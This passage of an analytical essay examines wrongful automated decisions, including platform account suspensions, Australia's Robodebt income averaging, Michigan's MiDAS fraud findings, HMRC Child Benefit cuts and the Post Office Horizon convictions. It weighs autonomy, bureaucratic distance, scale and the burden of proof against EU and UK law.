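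Even a careful appeal can come too late. In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta later said that automated protections had made a mistake, but restoring the account couldn't make up for the time the organisers had lost that afternoon. In Brazil, Meta told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. That limit would have been too slow for No Kings, since it is longer than the whole suspension.

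### The European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users in the European Union two main protections against such mistakes. One is that a platform that restricts a post or an account must give the user a statement of reasons, including the rule or law it relied on and whether it used automation. GFF, a German civil rights group, argued in a complaint about TikTok that the statement must also identify the content clearly enough for users to understand the facts behind the decision. None of the users in the BBC's cases learned which post had broken the rules, although Boussihmed's shop was in the Netherlands, where the Act applies.

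Users can also complain to the platform. The platform must have qualified staff supervise its decisions on these complaints and may not make those decisions solely by automated means, according to the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces.

The duty to give reasons mainly serves correct selection, because it's hard for users to point out a mistake without knowing what they are accused of. It applies equally to human decisions. The rule on complaints limits autonomy, but only after the harm has begun, since software may still make the original decision alone. Platforms now make about half of their moderation decisions without human control, according to heise online's *50 million times right*. Neither rule concerns remoteness.

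The rule on complaints could also prove weak. Supervising a decision requires less than making it, so an employee who approves a thousand rejections an hour could arguably satisfy the wording. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* includes a question to the European Commission about how it enforces this rule.

Complaints correct many mistakes. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested about 165 million decisions in two years and platforms reversed around 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million. The figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone considered the rest. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, and they won 52 percent of such cases in the first half of 2025. But those bodies need to see the evidence too, and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the vast majority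 of account suspensions, platforms don't provide the content needed to review the decision.

### When an automated decision is disrespectful

Few people feel insulted when a spam filter hides their email. Someone whose joke is wrongly deleted will complain that it was harmless, whether software or a person deleted it. The argument that letting a machine decide is disrespectful therefore seems to have no force for deleted posts. It could still hold for killing, because a factor can matter in one setting and not in another, as Kagan warned.

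The complaint is stronger when the platform accuses someone of abusing children. Ryan summed up Instagram's apology as "Sorry we called you a paedophile for two months". But his case differs in two ways, since he faced a serious accusation and also lost more.

The accusation seems to matter more than the size of the loss. Suppose a fire in a data centre destroys a woman's 20-year-old account. She loses as much as Ault did, but nobody has shown her disrespect. If software instead left her account alone and sent her a message calling her a child abuser, she would lose almost nothing but have good reason to be angry.

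It's less clear that the accuser has to be a machine for this to be wrong. A person who condemned her without hearing her side would treat her no better, and that may be what happened to Mark. When the accusation goes to the police, there is some appeal in the argument that only a being who understands what it does to a life should be allowed to make it. But a moderator who understands this and has only ten seconds for the case offers the accused very little.

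### The cost of leaving abuse online

Platforms can also harm people by doing too little. In 2025, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted only after she complained to employees she knew. Its staff first removed a different post that insulted her, and found the threats only when they looked again. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, upheld the eventual ban but criticised the delay. Software that recognised the bullseye could have protected her much sooner. The Board still wants platforms to prioritise human review in borderline cases.

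The stakes are higher still with child abuse. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's platforms sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. The Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study* says that in 2024 the centre treated over 51,000 reports as pressing enough to escalate, some because a child was in immediate danger. Such figures include some mistakes. Mark's son was one of the more than 4,260 potential new victims the centre counted in 2021. But turning off detection would abandon the children in the genuine cases, and having people check every copy of a known image would show those children's abuse to more strangers.

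A platform can automate some penalties and not others. Software could hide a suspicious picture at once, since a wrongly hidden picture is easy to restore, and a person could decide whether to close the account. YouTube did something similar in 2020 when it removed videos without issuing strikes. A platform could also freeze an account instead of deleting it, so that an innocent user would eventually get everything back.

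A real abuser who is asked for an explanation could destroy the evidence or hurt the child, which is a good reason to report some cases to the police without warning the user. That risk doesn't justify how Google treated Mark after the police had investigated him and found no crime, when he was asking only for his account back.

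## Debt and benefit enforcement

Governments can take money from people they wrongly believe owe it, including people on benefits, who usually have little to spare. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government did this to hundreds of thousands of people through an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia works out income support by the fortnight. Someone who earns well in one fortnight and nothing in the next should get less in the first and the full amount in the second. A royal commission explained how the Department of Human Services departed from this rule, in an overview that the law blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces. The process went roughly like this:

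1. The department got each recipient's earnings from the tax office, as reported by employers, and software compared them with what the recipient had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain why.
3. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.
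4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid that fortnight, the software counted an overpayment. The total became a debt, often with a 10 percent penalty.
5. The department deducted the debt from current benefits, took tax refunds or sent debt collectors.

Suppose Anna earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer reports A$19,500 for the year, which averages A$750 a fortnight. Suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. (The real rates were more complicated.)

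| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$750 | A$750 |
| Correct cut to her benefit | No benefit to cut | A$0 |
| Cut implied by averaging | No benefit to cut | A$300 |

Anna owes nothing, but averaging gives her a debt of 13 × A$300 = A$3,900, or A$4,290 with the penalty. If she had logged on and correctly confirmed that she earned A$19,500 that year, she would have got the same bill. Nobody warned people that this would happen.

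Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay never changes, but many people claim benefits because their pay has just changed. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the royal commission, notes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

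The department also made it hard to reply. It left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to force people online. It asked for earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Many letters went to old addresses. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online version, had debts that relied on averaging.

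The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and later refunded the money.

Each demand named one person and one sum. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that the government twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, for more than A$14,000. Often nobody had investigated the person's affairs, although such a specific bill looks like the result of an investigation. The department targeted individuals but did not select them correctly. Some people died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The harm also spread beyond the people billed, and the latest settlement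 covers bereaved partners and relatives who became mentally ill as a result of a death to which a false debt contributed.

### Who was responsible for Robodebt

In 2014 government lawyers advised officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the method of calculating payments would stay the same. Members of an appeals tribunal later set aside debts based on averaging, but the department corrected only those cases and kept averaging other people's income.

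The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct, so this is not a responsibility gap, even though many people contributed. One misled another department while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

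Justice Jonathan Beach, who approved the new settlement in June 2026, called technology itself "morally neutral". He criticised ministers and their departments for taking great risks while being "insulated and detached" from the consequences. This resembles immunity, except that they escaped the consequences of their own mistakes rather than retaliation.

Under the settlement agreed in 2025, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, on top of A$112 million from an earlier settlement. People who repaid a false debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 or try to prove larger losses. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027.

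### What human involvement changed

The department ran a manual version of Robodebt in 2015, before the online one, though the name suggests that a machine was to blame. Staff handled the cases, but they still treated the tax office's figures as enough to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond. Comparing the two versions comes close to isolating the role of autonomy, because a clerk who followed that rule would have sent Anna the same bill for A$3,900.

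Staff who were available later couldn't necessarily help either, since a person who isn't allowed to look at the evidence can give only nominal approval. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* summarises a whistleblower's complaint that they were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already supplied.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people hadn't appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

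| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

(The often-quoted figure of 93 percent comes from the first 22,427 cases reviewed, which FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported.)

The difference suggests that investigators helped, but the agency didn't choose their cases at random, so they may have started with clearer cases of fraud. They were also still wrong 44 percent of the time, which is a terrible error rate for finding fraud.

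One reason is that people used the same bad evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers an earlier stage of the review, when the agency was checking cases in which staff had some involvement. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, which was Robodebt's mistake over a shorter period. Someone who worked only in January could therefore seem to have worked while claiming benefits in March.

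The 85 percent figure doesn't mean that 85 percent of these people owed nothing. The agency said that most of the people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. That claim suits the agency, and it is hard to reconcile with the earlier results, since a quarterly average doesn't establish an overpayment. But whether the agency selected someone correctly depends on what it is accusing them of, because a person can be a proper target for a repayment letter and not for a fraud penalty.

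### Britain's child benefit suspensions

British officials made a similar mistake with different data. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In August 2025 it began using Home Office travel records to find claimants who seemed to have left the country for good, and it stopped their payments before asking whether they had.

Some of the families had never left the country. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* explains that the records included unused airline bookings, such as one for a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other families had flown from Belfast on holiday and come home through Dublin, as The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes.

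The Detail reports that HMRC suspended Child Benefit for some 23,800 families, about 13,700 of them wrongly, while about 9,600 were ineligible. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of more than 8,000 eligible claimants whose payments stopped without warning. Even by that count, about a third of the suspensions were mistakes.

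A low error rate can still produce a list with many mistakes, as with the hypothetical detector of fighters. If HMRC checked all 6.9 million families, 13,700 mistakes would be an error rate of only about 0.2 percent.

The scheme did find people who shouldn't have been receiving the money. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) puts the savings at £60 million and reports HMRC's estimate that it got back £14 for every £1 it spent. The government usually expects at least £3. These results are good for taxpayers, but the return doesn't include a missed rent payment or the hours a parent spent on the 70-question form. HMRC plans to resume the scheme with changes.

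### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in British branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many of these branches and had to make up any shortfall between Horizon's figures and the cash they held. Because of software errors, Horizon showed shortfalls that didn't exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself brought most of these cases.

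In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. The judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with those of 38 others, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

The Post Office's Horizon software supplied the false figures, but people decided to punish the sub-postmasters. Investigators questioned them, lawyers chose the charges, and juries or magistrates heard the contested cases. Calling the verdicts nominal because the jurors were so badly informed would make every conviction on false evidence nominal, however carefully the jury considered it. Post Office staff also made real choices, including not to disclose what they knew about Horizon's faults.

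The Horizon case therefore shows that this kind of wrong doesn't require autonomy. Many human decisions failed to protect the sub-postmasters, and anyone who thinks human decisions would have made Robodebt acceptable has to explain why. The case doesn't show that autonomy is harmless, though. A person might have noticed that Anna was unemployed for half the year, and in Michigan the findings that investigators handled were wrong less often. But a person can catch an error only if they have access to better evidence and are willing to doubt the computer.

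English law made Horizon harder to question, because courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence about Horizon's faults, so the defendants had to challenge the system without it.

### Bureaucratic distance

Post Office investigators met face to face with many of the sub-postmasters they accused. In Australia, people could ask for help at a government office, but managers had told compliance officers to direct them to the website. Being physically close to the officials dealing with them did little good for either group.

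In *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023) give a different account of distance. They use "proximity distance" to mean distance in space, time or culture. They use "bureaucratic distance" to mean the separation an organisation creates through hierarchy, complex processes in which each person does a small part, and "principlism", a blind attachment to rules.

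Robodebt involved all three kinds of bureaucratic distance. Ministers demanded savings, and the pressure passed down through the department. Income figures went from employers to the tax office and then to the department, and debt collectors sometimes took over. The averaging rule treated people as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight, even if they had been out of work for months.

Bureaucratic distance overlaps with what Leveringhaus calls causal distance. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin also say that AI increases moral distance because there is no human in the loop, which conflates distance with autonomy. The Post Office had plenty of bureaucratic distance even though humans were in every part of the loop. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin's paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure whether officials who are closer to claimants make fewer mistakes. They accept that distance can help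 by making favouritism less likely. A clerk who knew Anna might treat her leniently because they were friends, or harshly because they weren't friends.

Suppose the official handling Anna's case sits in front of her but has to average her income. Anna gets the false bill. If the official instead works in another city but can phone her old employer and cancel the debt, Anna doesn't get the bill. Physical distance therefore matters much less than what the official is allowed to find out and do.

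Talking to someone in person can still help people answer an accusation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more face-to-face support for vulnerable people, some of whom couldn't use the website at all. This supports giving them someone to talk to, but it doesn't imply that a false debt is worse when it is issued from far away. A phone number on the letter would also have helped many people.

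### Scale and the burden of proof

Robodebt might have been wrong mainly because it was so large. The department used to examine about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment, but from September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week. At the old rate, the 866,857 discrepancies in the original plan would have taken about 43 years to review. Before automation, staff sometimes estimated income by averaging it, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. The automated system used the same method to raise hundreds of thousands of debts.

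Scale accounts for the amount of harm, but not for any one person's complaint. Anna would have had the same complaint if the department had sent a letter only to her. Horizon produced roughly one conviction a week, and a wrongful conviction usually does far more damage than a false debt.

Scale can help expose a wrong. Newspapers were running many Robodebt stories within about four months of the full launch, although the government kept the scheme going for nearly three more years. By contrast, sub-postmasters were spread across the country, and the Horizon helpline told some of them that nobody else was having trouble. It took about twenty years for the courts to start clearing their names.

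The rival explanation is that the government made people prove they didn't owe money. Suppose data matching flags 1,000 people, of whom 300 were overpaid, and 40 percent reply, as in the Australian pilots. Suppose too that people who owe money are as likely to reply as people who don't, and that every reply settles the case correctly.

| How the agency treats silence | Correct bills | False bills | Overpayments it misses |
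|---|---|---|---|
| As proof of a debt | 300 | 420 | 0 |
| As no proof of a debt | 120 | 0 | 180 |

The software, the data and the number of people are the same in both rows, so only the burden of proof can account for the 420 false bills. The agency could avoid both kinds of error by asking employers about the 600 people who didn't reply. The Australian department had legal powers to do this and had used them before. But asking employers would have required many more staff, and the predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The two explanations are connected because reversing the burden of proof made the scale affordable.

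It is sometimes fair for the state to make people prove something. A taxpayer who can't produce a receipt may lose a deduction, but she knew she had to keep the receipt and is the one claiming the deduction. The Australian department, however, asked for payslips it had told people they could throw away. The Post Office had better access to the evidence than the people it accused. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had effectively tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on Horizon as a real loss unless the accused could show otherwise.

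The Michigan court also saw the wrong as procedural. "Every settlement class member's claim arises out of this lack of due process," it wrote in an order quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The state agreed to pay $20 million to people who had lost money without a chance to give their side, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

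Australia's settlement is less consistent on this point. People who turned out to owe at least as much as the department had taken from them can still get A$1,000 if they show that the original averaged debt caused them a loss. The settlement therefore treats a badly proved debt as a wrong even when the person owed money. But people who answered the letters with their own income records, and so never had an averaged debt, get nothing. Excluding them makes sense if the unlawful debt was the only wrong, but not if the burden of proof was also a wrong, because they bore it too. Some may have spent weeks looking for old payslips.

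HMRC has since changed the burden of proof somewhat. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that HMRC will contact parents first and give them a month to confirm that they still live in the country. If a family with one child has emigrated, the delay costs a little over £100, which seems a small amount to spend to avoid cutting off families who haven't left. But parents who miss the letter could still lose their payments, so HMRC has delayed the harm without taking on the whole burden of proof.

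The burden of proof better explains what these agencies did to each person. Scale is a separate concern, because an agency that saves money by not checking its evidence has a reason to send more letters.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law regulates automated decisions of this kind mainly through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. For decisions under a contract or by consent, people must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result.

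The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having a person sign whatever the software recommends. The European Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA wouldn't explain in detail how it had calculated the score, and it argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the woman might have had no one to ask for an explanation, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

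The ruling offers a good test of whether a clerk's approval is only nominal, which is how often the outcome departs from the score. This is a better sign of whether the clerk's judgment makes any difference than the time spent on each file. However, a clerk who always agrees with an excellent score may still be thinking about each case.

Robodebt would probably have breached a rule like Article 22, because software raised debts without human review and no law authorised averaging. The SCHUFA ruling might cover the Michigan cases that went to investigators, if the investigators relied heavily on MiDAS. But that ruling concerned a prediction about whether someone would repay, and an average of past wages isn't a prediction. Article 22 wouldn't have helped the sub-postmasters, because people decided to prosecute them and a separate European law covers criminal proceedings.

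Article 22 also does little for people who do not respond. A right to contest a decision helps people who open the letter, understand it and have the evidence, but most people in the Australian pilots never contacted the agency. A rule that an agency must check its evidence before taking money would also protect these people, whether a person or a machine applied it.

Legal limits on automated decisions are loosening. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. Companies could automate decisions for contracts even where a person could have made them. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions as long as people can find out about them, object and ask for human intervention. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records.

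### Taking money from bank accounts

Under Robodebt, the Australian department could order banks to hand over a former recipient's savings, and it automatically issued the vast majority of its orders to banks and the tax office, according to Self Employed Australia's extracts.

Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 gives the Department for Work and Pensions a similar power over people who owe it money and no longer receive benefits or a regular wage from which it could deduct the debt. The department must notify them and let them object before it takes the money. This is much better than sending a demand to an old address, provided the notice arrives and somebody has properly established the debt.

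HMRC has also resumed taking unpaid tax directly from bank accounts, and its policy is to visit debtors in person first. A visit lets officials confirm that they have the right person and notice if the debtor is too ill to deal with HMRC's letters. This is another practical benefit of being nearby, like the face-to-face support the Australian commission recommended.

The 2025 Act also lets the department require banks to look for claimants who may not be eligible, for example because they have more than £16,000 in savings, the limit for some benefits. Banks can see how much is in an account but not always whether it counts towards the limit. Compensation for the Horizon scandal does not count, so a former sub-postmaster who claims benefits could come under suspicion because the government compensated her for an earlier false accusation. Ministers have said that a person will decide what to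 do in each case. That person will need to ask her where the money came from before stopping her benefits.
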